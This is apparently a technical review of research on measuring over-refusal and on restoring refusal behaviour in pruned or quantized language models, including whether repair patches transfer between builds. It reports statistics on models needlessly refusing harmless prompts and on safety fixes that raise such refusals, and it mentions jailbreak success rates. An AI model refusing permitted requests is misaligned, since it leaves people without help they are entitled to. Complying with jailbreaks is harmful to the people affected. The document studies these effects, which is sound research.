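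*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others name a harmless target or a fictional setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions with as little changed as possible, for example asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. A model that reacts only to alarming words will treat both versions alike.

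The system prompt can change how often a model refuses safe prompts. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. A tester therefore has to use the same system prompt when comparing a model before and after a repair.

XSTest is easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of the test's safe prompts. They automatically built a much larger test. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The refusal rate on the hard set is useful for comparing versions of a model, but it greatly overstates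 how often ordinary users get a needless refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts may still be harmful, so a few refusals are correct.

OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on these and on the harmless prompts was 0.89. This is a good reason to measure both rates after a repair, though it doesn't prove that a repair must raise both.

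Counting partial refusals can change how repairs compare. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary safety fine-tuning raised full refusals on OR-Bench's hard set from 26.2% to 39.9%, while the paper's method raised them only to 30.1%. But the paper's method also led to partial refusals on 9.7% of the prompts, compared with 1.0% for fine-tuning. Counting both kinds, the totals were 39.8% for the paper's method and 40.9% for fine-tuning.

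### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The request contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training a model to refuse it can also make the model associate those phrases with refusal.

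To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o also wrote looser versions that shared less and less with the original. The researchers then fine-tuned an uncompressed Llama-3-8B whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The loss was

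loss = *α* × (loss on refusals) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on ordinary answers)

so *α* = 1 means training on refusals alone. These are the shares of harmless rewrites that the model refused:

| Rewrites | Before training | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful prompts | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosest | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After refusal-only training, the model refused all of the closest rewrites. Giving ordinary answers four-fifths of the weight reduced refusals, but the model still refused most of these rewrites. It refused looser rewrites less often, which suggests that it had learned to react to the harmless wording.

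The ordinary answers came from Alpaca, where few prompts resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with only 248 examples based on the harmless rewrites, each with a helpful answer:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average of three sets | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
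| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |

The 248 look-alikes worked far better than the 22,000 general examples, and they are easy to make because the developer already has the harmful prompts. But they were only a partial remedy. In Xue and colleagues' results, all five rates of refusing harmless prompts stayed above the starting level, although their paper says the method brought them below it. They also tested the remedy only on uncompressed models that hardly refused anything at the start. Those models needed a much larger change than a compressed model that has lost a tenth of its refusals.

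### What a balanced score hides

Researchers often combine the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals into one number. Xue and colleagues add the two average rates, so lower is better. Their Llama model scored 89.95 before training, when it answered nearly everything, and 90.04 after training with Alpaca, when it refused nearly everything.

Dhoka and colleagues' balanced score has the same weakness. If *U* is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses and *H* is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, then

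balanced score = (*U* + 1 − *H*) / 2 = 0.5 + (*U* − *H*) / 2

The score depends only on the difference between the refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts. A model that refuses 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones scores (0.97 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.73. A model that refuses 52% and 6% gets the same score, (0.52 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.73.

Suppose each model receives 1,000 alarming-sounding requests, of which 100 are harmful. The more cautious model answers 3 harmful requests and refuses 459 harmless ones. The other answers 48 harmful requests and refuses 54 harmless ones. People running a public chatbot and people running an internal tool for security staff might reasonably prefer different models, but they couldn't choose between them from the score.

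### Healing models that have lost layers

Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters: two of 16 layers each from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose cuts small enough that the damage could still be measured, because removing four layers from Llama had reduced five of the six abilities they tested to chance level. The chosen cuts almost eliminated function calling and mathematics in all four models, and refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

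The healing data consisted of six pools of about 1,300 prompts each, one each for structured output, function calling, instruction following, school mathematics, safety and general instructions. The safety pool mixed harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with ordinary Alpaca instructions. It contained no harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

For each model, the researchers collected answers from the unpruned version, removed outputs such as wrong mathematics answers and invalid function calls, and kept up to 1,000 answers per pool. They describe no similar check on the safety answers, so harmful answers and needless refusals could have stayed in the data.

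The main recipe trained rank-16 adapters in every remaining layer. Each update used 16 examples of at most 512 tokens each. Training on 1 million tokens, counting both prompts and answers, took 239 to 371 updates, and training on 4.48 million took 1,337 to 1,493.

The researchers compared three ways of dividing the tokens among the pools. The simplest gave every pool an equal share, so the safety pool received about 167,000 tokens from a budget of 1 million and 747,000 from a budget of 4.48 million. Another gave more tokens to the abilities that pruning had damaged most. The third used a planner, which ran 21 short trials on 3.48 million tokens before the final run on 1 million, for the same total as the larger equal-share budget.

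For Qwen, the planner gave the safety pool no tokens at all. These are Qwen's results on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The unsafe rates marked "about" follow from the published balanced scores and harmless rates:

| Version of Qwen | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Healed without safety data, 1 million tokens | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |
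| Healed in proportion to damage, 1 million | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Healed with equal shares, 1 million | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Healed with equal shares, 4.48 million | about 98% | 52% | 0.73 |

Healing with equal shares restored both Qwen's refusals of unsafe prompts and its over-refusal. The repair succeeded if the goal was to restore the original model, but the original refused half of the harmless prompts. The longer run ended with a refusal rate of 51% on these prompts, compared with 59% for the shorter run. This difference could be chance, because with only 100 harmless prompts, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

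Dhoka and colleagues say the healed model kept its teacher's over-refusal. It can't have learned this simply by copying refusals of XSTest-like prompts, because the safety pool deliberately excluded such prompts. Learning to refuse harmful prompts may have revived a general readiness to refuse, or the refusals may have spread to harmless wording, as they did in Xue and colleagues' models. The teacher still seems to matter, because the same recipe left the other three models refusing only 16% to 21% of harmless prompts at 1 million tokens.

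The version healed in proportion to damage had the best balance. Its safety pool probably received around 5% of the tokens, judging by the damage on the test prompts, compared with 17% under equal shares. This does not establish that a small dose of safety data restores many refusals without much over-refusal, because the shares of the other pools changed too. In the other models, refusal rates on harmless prompts were only one to four points lower with damage-based shares than with equal ones.

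Before pruning, Qwen's refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts differed by 46 points. The balanced score after pruning implies a difference of only about 17 points. In the run without safety data, healing on the other pools brought the difference back to 44. General healing had apparently restored much of Qwen's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but the healed model was still less ready to refuse than the original.

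The trade-off was worse for SmolLM2. With equal shares, it refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones. With a variant of the planner, it refused 43% and 8%. Refusals therefore fell by 13 points on harmless prompts but by 32 points on unsafe ones, and the balanced score fell from 0.77 to about 0.67. Longer training with equal shares didn't help either. At 4.48 million tokens, SmolLM2 refused 23% of harmless prompts and, by the same arithmetic as above, only about 67% of unsafe ones.

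Dhoka and colleagues tested four small models with one pruning method and only English prompts, and they didn't test quantized models. They counted refusals by searching for phrases in the first 300 characters of each response, which found 88% of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample. They didn't check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so a fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in ASR.

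### Preference training and stronger interventions

Chen and colleagues didn't report over-refusal for preference training, so the nearest comparison is with an uncompressed Mistral-7B. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) trained this model with DPO for one epoch on PKU-SafeRLHF. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 17.0%, and refusals of harmless JailbreakBench prompts rose from 22.7% to 23.7%. The small rise is only mildly reassuring, because the training made the model only slightly safer. It is weak evidence about stronger DPO repairs like those Chen and colleagues report, which cut the ASR to about 2%.

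Stronger interventions had a much higher cost. Si and colleagues tested a long prompt that tells the model to put safety first, and their own method, which removes at least 3% of the weights. Their method favours weights that are more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones. They tried both on an 8-bit build as well:

| Intervention | Unsafe answers, uncompressed | Harmless refused, uncompressed | Unsafe answers, 8-bit | Harmless refused, 8-bit |
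|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | – | – |
| Safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 0% | 60.3% |
| Safety pruning | 1.2% | 46.0% | 3.8% | 41.0% |

Another method, which trains the model to produce random output in response to unsafe prompts, gave no unsafe answers but refused every harmless prompt.

In the 8-bit columns, safety pruning made the model more cautious than the uncompressed original and nearly doubled its needless refusals. This was not the side effect of a repair in the usual sense, because 8-bit compression had not made the model less safe.

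Si and colleagues also found a case in which both rates improved. Further preference training had made a full-precision Llama-3-8B less safe. Safety pruning then reduced its unsafe answers from 20.2% to 3.7% and its refusals of harmless prompts from 43.0% to 24.3%. The quality score of its ordinary answers fell from 8.61 to 7.13 out of 10. Still, the result suggests that a model whose safety has weakened can regain it without refusing more harmless requests.

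### Better answers to learn from

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to a repair won't help if the unpruned model, which supplies the training answers, refuses them. If a developer gave the unpruned Qwen 1,000 such prompts and it refused 51%, as on XSTest, the training set would contain 510 needless refusals. Preference training that always favours the unpruned model's answer has the same problem.

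A developer can easily remove those 510 refusals with a judge model, but that leaves only the prompts that Qwen already handles well. The developer could instead take the missing answers from a better-balanced model and keep the original model's refusals for harmful prompts. Dhoka and colleagues' results suggest that a balanced teacher may be worthwhile, but they don't test this directly because each pruned model's only teacher was its own unpruned version.

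The wording of refusals may matter as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 Alpaca examples. They kept the prompts the same and varied only whether the safety answers contained a stock refusal sentence, an explanation of the danger, or both. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety answers used in training | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
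|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 48% |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 2% | 60% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested action | 4% | 80% |

Leaving out the refusal sentence greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model answered slightly more of another set of harmful requests (6%, up from 2%). Kim and Kim argue that the model links a stock opening to superficial features of harmful prompts, while an explanation forces it to learn what is wrong with the request.

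It is unclear whether this would help a compressed chat model. A short repair can rely on the model's usual refusal opening, but training on explanations alone would teach it a new style. That would probably take more updates, and it would make keyword searches for refusals less reliable. Kim and Kim used QLoRA to train on 4-bit weights, but their base models had no safety training for compression to damage. A cautious version would keep the original model's refusals and prefer those that name the specific danger.

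### Stopping at the original model's rates

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) aims to match the original model's refusals without exceeding them. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Using fewer experts per token makes the model faster but can also weaken refusal. Qwen1.5-MoE normally uses four routed experts. With three, its attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0% under a jailbreak that told it not to refuse.

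SafeStart uses all four experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to fewer. This brought the attack success rate to within 0.6 points of the original model's. On XSTest, the original model refused 97.0% of unsafe prompts and 24.0% of safe ones. The three-expert version refused 95.5% and 18.8%, and SafeStart restored both rates to those of the original model.

The exact match on XSTest is limited evidence, because the test detected refusals from the beginning of the reply, which SafeStart computes just as the original model does. The jailbreak result is stronger evidence, because a judge model evaluated much more of each reply. SafeStart also involves no training and needs the full set of experts in memory, so it can't repair a build whose original weights are gone.

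Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treat a change in ASR as equivalent to zero when its 90% confidence interval lies within three points of zero. The same standard would suit a trained repair. A developer could save the patch every few updates and stop when refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts meet it. The comparison should be with the uncompressed model rather than the compressed model before repair, because quantization alone can change over-refusal.

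Such a rule needs more prompts than many studies use. Suppose 10% of the prompts change outcome, half in each direction. The 90% interval then extends to either side by approximately

1.645 × √(0.10 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of prompts. This is 5.2 points for 100 prompts, 3.3 for XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 1.6 for OR-Bench's hard set of about 1,000. XSTest is therefore slightly too small for a three-point margin, even when the measured rates are identical. The developer should also keep some prompts for a final test of the chosen patch.

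Dhoka and colleagues trained their pruned models for fixed numbers of tokens, so they didn't test this kind of stopping rule. Under the rule, a repaired version of their Qwen model that refused half of the harmless prompts would also have passed. A developer who finds the original model too cautious should set a lower target for refusals of harmless prompts before training and choose training answers that suit that target.

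## Whether a repair works on a different compressed version

One model may circulate in many builds, and a developer who has repaired one of them will want to know whether the patch works on the others. This involves four separate questions:

- Does the same patch work at another bit-width, for example on a 3-bit build after training on a 4-bit one?
- Does it work on a build made with another method at the same bit-width, such as AWQ instead of GPTQ?
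- Does it work at another sparsity?
- Does the same recipe work if the developer reruns it on every build and gets a new patch each time?

Published claims that a repair is general are mostly about rerunning the same method on each compressed model. Chen and colleagues report results for Q-resafe at four bit-widths, but their algorithm takes the rejected answers in its training pairs from the quantized model it is repairing, so each build gets its own pairs and its own patch. This helps someone who can train every build, but not someone who wants to download one patch file and attach it to a build they already have.

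Some patches can't be moved to another build. If a developer merged an adapter into one build and deleted the original file, no adapter is left to attach to a different one. An adapter trained on a model with some layers removed has no matrices for those layers in a version that keeps them. An adapter saved as a separate file, or a prefix, will at least load on any build whose layers have the same shapes.

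### The refusal margin

Compression and repair both change the refusal margin, which is how far the refusal score exceeds the compliance score at a reply's first token. To a first approximation,

margin after repair = original margin + effect of compression error + effect of patch

Suppose the uncompressed model has a margin of 1.0 on some harmful request. In build A, the compression error lowers the margin by 1.5, to −0.5, and the build complies. A patch that adds 1.5 brings the margin back to 1.0. In build B, the error lowers the margin by 3.0, so the same patch leaves it at −0.5 and the build still complies. In build C, the error raises the margin by 0.5, and the patch takes it to 3.0.

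Patched build C refuses the harmful request very firmly, but it may also refuse harmless ones. If the uncompressed model has a margin of −1.5 on a harmless request that sounds dangerous, patched build A also has a margin of −1.5 and answers it. Patched build C has a margin of −1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.5 and refuses it.

The uncompressed model counts as another build, with an error of zero. A patch trained on build A and applied to the uncompressed model at 16 bits would give a margin of 2.5 on the harmful request, so here too the patch would make the model more cautious than before.

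The formula comes from treating small changes to the weights as additive. If *g* is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, *E* the compression error and *P* the patch, then

margin(*W* + *E* + *P*) ≈ margin(*W*) + *g* · *E* + *g* · *P*

The term *g* · *E* depends on the direction of the error as well as its size, so two errors of equal size can move the margin in opposite directions. The gradient also differs between prompts, so a single number per build is only an average across prompts. The approximation leaves out any interaction between the error and the patch, which could matter at 2 or 3 bits.

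*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests a similar additive model on reward models, which score answers so that software can pick the better one. Quantization adds noise to the margin, which is the difference between two scores. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the changed decisions had original margins within twice the noise scale. The additive model was less accurate for language models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, including some with margins three to five times the noise scale.

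*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that changes were concentrated among uncertain answers, in a decision model called Clef-flash. Questions on which the original's top probability was below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test but accounted for 90% of the changed answers in a Q4_K_M build. One 4-bit build also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the original was at least 90% confident. Neither study measured refusal, but Kaya cites a comparison in which the refusals that failed were those that had been weakest in the original model.

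If compression mostly removes refusals that were already weak, a modest push towards refusing could help several compressed versions. Each version's own error determines whether it needs a push and how large that push should be.

### Kaya's test of the rounding error

Kaya asked whether a 4-bit build behaves differently because of its particular rounding error, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The models were the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the main format was plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights.

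In the forced-start test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which came from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. A judge model then recorded whether the tested model went on to give harmful content. In the free-start test, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

An 8-bit build served as a control. It assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the original did. In the forced start, however, its replies matched the original's word for word only 7% to 35% of the time, depending on the model. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but these changes nearly cancelled out, and the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Kaya therefore looked for changes in the overall rate of harmful replies.

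These are the changes at 4 bits, in percentage points, where a positive number means more compliance:

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were significant after correction for multiple tests, and they have opposite signs. The size of the first is uncertain, since it is +19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The two estimates differ mainly because many replies hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply.

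The 4-bit Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at spotting harm. It resembles build C, and a patch that pushed it further towards refusing would probably make it refuse even more harmless requests.

Kaya then made imitation errors. For each weight matrix, the rounding error *E* is the 4-bit matrix minus the original. Adding *E* to the original reproduces the 4-bit model, and adding −*E* gives a mirror image that is equally far from the original in the opposite direction. Other versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. Two more versions halved and doubled the real error:

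| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, so disturbing the weights by this much has no consistent effect. The real error had a consistent effect that grew roughly in proportion to its size, and the estimate changed sign in the mirror image. A small change should behave this way if the additive formula is about right.

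The case is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real change, so part of the effect may come from the sizes of the errors within each group rather than their exact arrangement. Neither mirror image differed significantly from the original, though each differed clearly from the real build. Six random draws give only a rough idea of what other disturbances would do.

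Kaya also compared builds from different quantizers. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format in which blocks of weights share a scale:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Plain rounding, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 | – |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
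| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The change seen in Qwen also appeared with AWQ but not MXFP4, while the change seen in Llama appeared with MXFP4 but not AWQ. Q4_K_M showed no significant change in either model, although it uses as many bits as the build with groups of 32, which did change Qwen.

Measuring the models' internal activations didn't explain the pattern. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real error moved the activations away from the direction associated with refusal, as expected. But MXFP4 and one of the random versions moved them nearly as far without making the model more compliant, so a developer can't use this measurement to decide which builds need a patch.

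The name of the compression method also doesn't reliably predict how much refusal a model will lose. Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, but seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds that Kadadekar tested lost at least 12 points of refusal. The two studies used different prompts and software, and mostly different models.

### What this implies for a patch

Kaya tested no patch, so any conclusion about transfer is an inference. The plainly rounded Llama build complied with jailbreaks about 10 points less often than the original model, so a patch that made it match the original would raise its compliance by that much. If the same patch had the same effect on the Q4_K_M build, which already complied 2.5 points more often than the original, that build would end up about 13 points more compliant than the original. Moving a patch between two 4-bit builds could therefore make the second one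 less safe.

A patch might also cancel the rounding error itself. In Kaya's Llama builds, the error was typically 9.3% of the size of the weight matrix with plain rounding and 11.1% with GPTQ, and the cosine similarity between the two errors was 0.32. Suppose a patch removed the first error completely. Added to the GPTQ build, it would leave an error of

√(11.1² + 9.3² − 2 × 0.32 × 11.1 × 9.3) = 12.0%

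The patch would move the GPTQ build slightly further from the original weights. It would bring the build closer only if the cosine between the build's error and that of plain rounding exceeded about 0.42. For MXFP4, where this cosine is only 0.07, the patch would raise the remaining error from 11.8% to 14.5%.

Changing the bit-width raises the same problem. In the earlier rounding example, a weight of 0.045 became 0.0400 at 4 bits and 0.0514 at 3 bits. Adding 0.005 corrects the 4-bit weight but raises the 3-bit weight to 0.0564, nearly doubling its error.

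Pruning is more favourable to reusing a repair, at least between neighbouring sparsity levels. Magnitude pruning at 50% removes every weight that it removes at 40%, plus some larger ones. For normally distributed weights, the cosine between the two pruning errors is about 0.70. Between 20% and 50% sparsity it is only 0.24, because the smallest fifth of the weights contributes little to the error at 50%. A patch merged under the 40% mask would also lose its changes at the additional positions that the 50% mask sets to zero. The cosine calculation doesn't apply to SparseGPT, which also adjusts the surviving weights.

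A short repair with a small adapter probably can't cancel much of the rounding error. It is more likely to raise the refusal margin in general, as Zhang and colleagues' one-example repair seems to do. Such a patch should have a similar effect on many builds, which makes it easier to reuse but means it also raises the margin on builds that don't need it. A developer could correct for this by scaling the adapter's strength for each build. In the margin example, build B needs the patch at twice its strength and build C needs none. Choosing the strength requires testing each build on harmful and harmless requests, but no further training.

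Some evidence suggests that different quantization methods damage the same inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors on individual web texts had an average correlation of 0.82 between methods. This fits with Kaya's results if the uncompressed model determines which inputs are fragile, while the rounding error determines the direction in which the output shifts on each one. On ordinary text a shift in either direction counts as damage, but a shift in the refusal margin can make a refusal more or less likely. If the same inputs are also fragile across methods for harmful requests, the prompts that expose failures in one compressed version would be worth including in the repair data for another, even if the patch itself doesn't transfer.

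Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, sent 300 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench to Qwen3-4B and two 4-bit builds of it. The judge counted 44 harmful answers from the uncompressed model, 33 from the AWQ build and 57 from the build labelled INT4. They report no significance test. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, neither build differs convincingly from the original, but a gap as large as the one between the two builds would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The AWQ build showed no increase in harmful answers for a patch sized for the INT4 build to repair.

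The same study includes a case that a refusal patch probably can't fix in either build. According to the judge, the INT4 version of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 77.6% of the requests, up from 56.7%, but 42% of its responses were too repetitive to count as coherent.

### Adapters shared between models

Published tests of one refusal patch on several versions of a model are hard to find, as are tests that train a safety adapter on a 4-bit version and then run it at 16 bits. Going from higher to lower precision, Bianchi and colleagues' safety training still worked when they ran the models at 8 bits, where rounding errors are small.

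The nearest experiment on compressed models measures accuracy at classifying text. Ye, Tang and Ngai (2025), in *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization*, worked mainly with RoBERTa-Large, a model far smaller than today's chat models. They quantized it to many different mixtures of bit-widths, choosing the precision separately for each layer. They then compared a separate adapter for each build, one adapter trained on several builds at once, and their own method, CoA-LoRA, which adjusts the adapter to each build. These are the accuracies with integer formats at an average of 3 and 6 bits:

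| Task | Separate, 3 bits | Shared, 3 bits | CoA-LoRA, 3 bits | Separate, 6 bits | Shared, 6 bits | CoA-LoRA, 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 81.5% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 77.0% | 85.6% |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 85.4% | 77.7% | 86.2% | 88.3% | 87.9% | 89.3% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 73.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
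| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 82.9% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 84.4% | 93.2% |

The shared adapter lost up to 15 points, but the loss varied widely by task and was close to zero on one. With NormalFloat, the family of formats that includes NF4, the shared adapter beat the separate ones by an average of 8.1 points on MNLI and 2.9 on QNLI. Sharing can evidently work, but this adapter was trained on several builds, which is easier than applying a patch to a build it wasn't trained on.

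CoA-LoRA uses a small network that takes each layer's settings as input and produces a small matrix to adjust that layer's adapter. On new mixtures of bit-widths, its accuracy stayed within one point of its accuracy on the training mixtures. However, only the quick method of making an adapter carries over to a new build. The method needs the original weights every time, because it computes the starting adapter from the difference between the uncompressed and quantized weights. A version for refusals would be worth trying, but the new mixtures all used the same quantization scheme, so the results don't show whether it could handle a different one.

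In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) moved one safety patch from an aligned model to others in the same family, but the models were uncompressed fine-tunes. To make the patch, they found a direction in the aligned model's activations that separates contrasting groups of prompts, and turned it into a rank-1 weight change without any training.

On average, the eight other models in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored 4.9 points lower for safety than the aligned model, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. This made the average patched model safer than the aligned model, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. Before the patch, scores ranged from 17.5 points below the aligned model's to 6.2 points above it, so a fixed patch had to be too weak for some models or too strong for others. The base model, which never had the aligned model's training, scored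 lowest.

In the Qwen3-1.7B family, the other models had lost no safety on average, but the patch still raised their safety above the original model's, and the trade-off with over-refusal and general ability was sharper. Han and Takahashi's results are encouraging for reusing a patch within a family, but they also show the overshoot that the margin formula predicts when a model needs little repair.

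### Q-realign

Tan and colleagues avoid moving a patch by making the repair part of quantization. Their method, Q-realign, learns two kinds of settings for each layer: factors that rescale the activations, and limits at which the quantizer clips large weights. To push the activations for harmful prompts away from the harmless side, it minimizes

log(1 + exp(−(*v* · *h* + *c*)))

where *h* is the layer's quantized activation, and *v* and *c* define the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts in the original aligned model.

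Tan and colleagues fit the boundaries once per aligned model, in about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and reuse them for every fine-tuned version of it. The quantization settings control the rounding itself, so a new bit-width needs a new run, with 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Anyone who already has a finished build would have to go back to the higher-precision weights.

The Q-realign paper tested its repair at several bit-widths on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that fine-tuning had made less safe. Before the repair, the model gave harmful answers to 44.2% of test requests. Q-realign reduced this to 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, and to 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With both at 4 bits, the rate fell to 2.9%. But the text also became less coherent, and accuracy on a general knowledge test was 28.4%, compared with 47.8% at 8 bits. The method works at more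 than one precision, at least for damage from fine-tuning, but the low rate of harmful answers with both at 4 bits reflects a broken model.

### A grid of builds and patches

A direct test of transfer would train a patch on each of several builds and try every patch on every build. If the additive formula held exactly, the example with builds A, B and C would give these margins on the harmful request:

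| Patch trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Build A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Build B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Build C | −1.0 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each build returns to the original margin of 1.0 with its own patch, which corresponds to rerunning the recipe. The other cells show the results of reusing a patch on a different build. The patch from build C makes builds A and B less safe because it was trained to undo an increase in refusal.

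Llama-3.2-3B would be a good model for the real experiment, since some of its builds have lost refusals and others have gained them. The builds could be AWQ and GPTQ versions that refuse too little, Kaya's plainly rounded version, a Q4_K_M version, a 3-bit version and an 8-bit control. Adding the uncompressed model makes seven. Training a patch on each model and testing it on all seven would give 49 combinations, plus seven tests without a patch. Three random seeds per patch would require 21 short training runs. Pruned builds at 30%, 40% and 50% sparsity could form a separate, smaller grid.

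When compressed versions of a model run in different programs, differences between the programs could easily be mistaken for differences between the versions. Kaya's method avoids this by converting every version's weights back to 16-bit numbers, keeping the rounding errors, and running them all in the same software. For Llama-3.2-3B, the converted 4-bit model chose the same first token as the actual 4-bit model on 99.5% of prompts. The patches should stay separate from the weights, so that merging doesn't erase some of them.

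Each combination needs two refusal rates, one on harmful requests and one on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with about 1,000 prompts of each kind. The tester should also record the margins at the first token, which would show why a patch transfers or fails. If a patch raises the margin by about the same amount in every build, its effect is general, and adjusting its strength for each build may be enough. If it raises the margin mainly in the build it was trained on, it cancels that build's particular error, and every new build will need its own repair.
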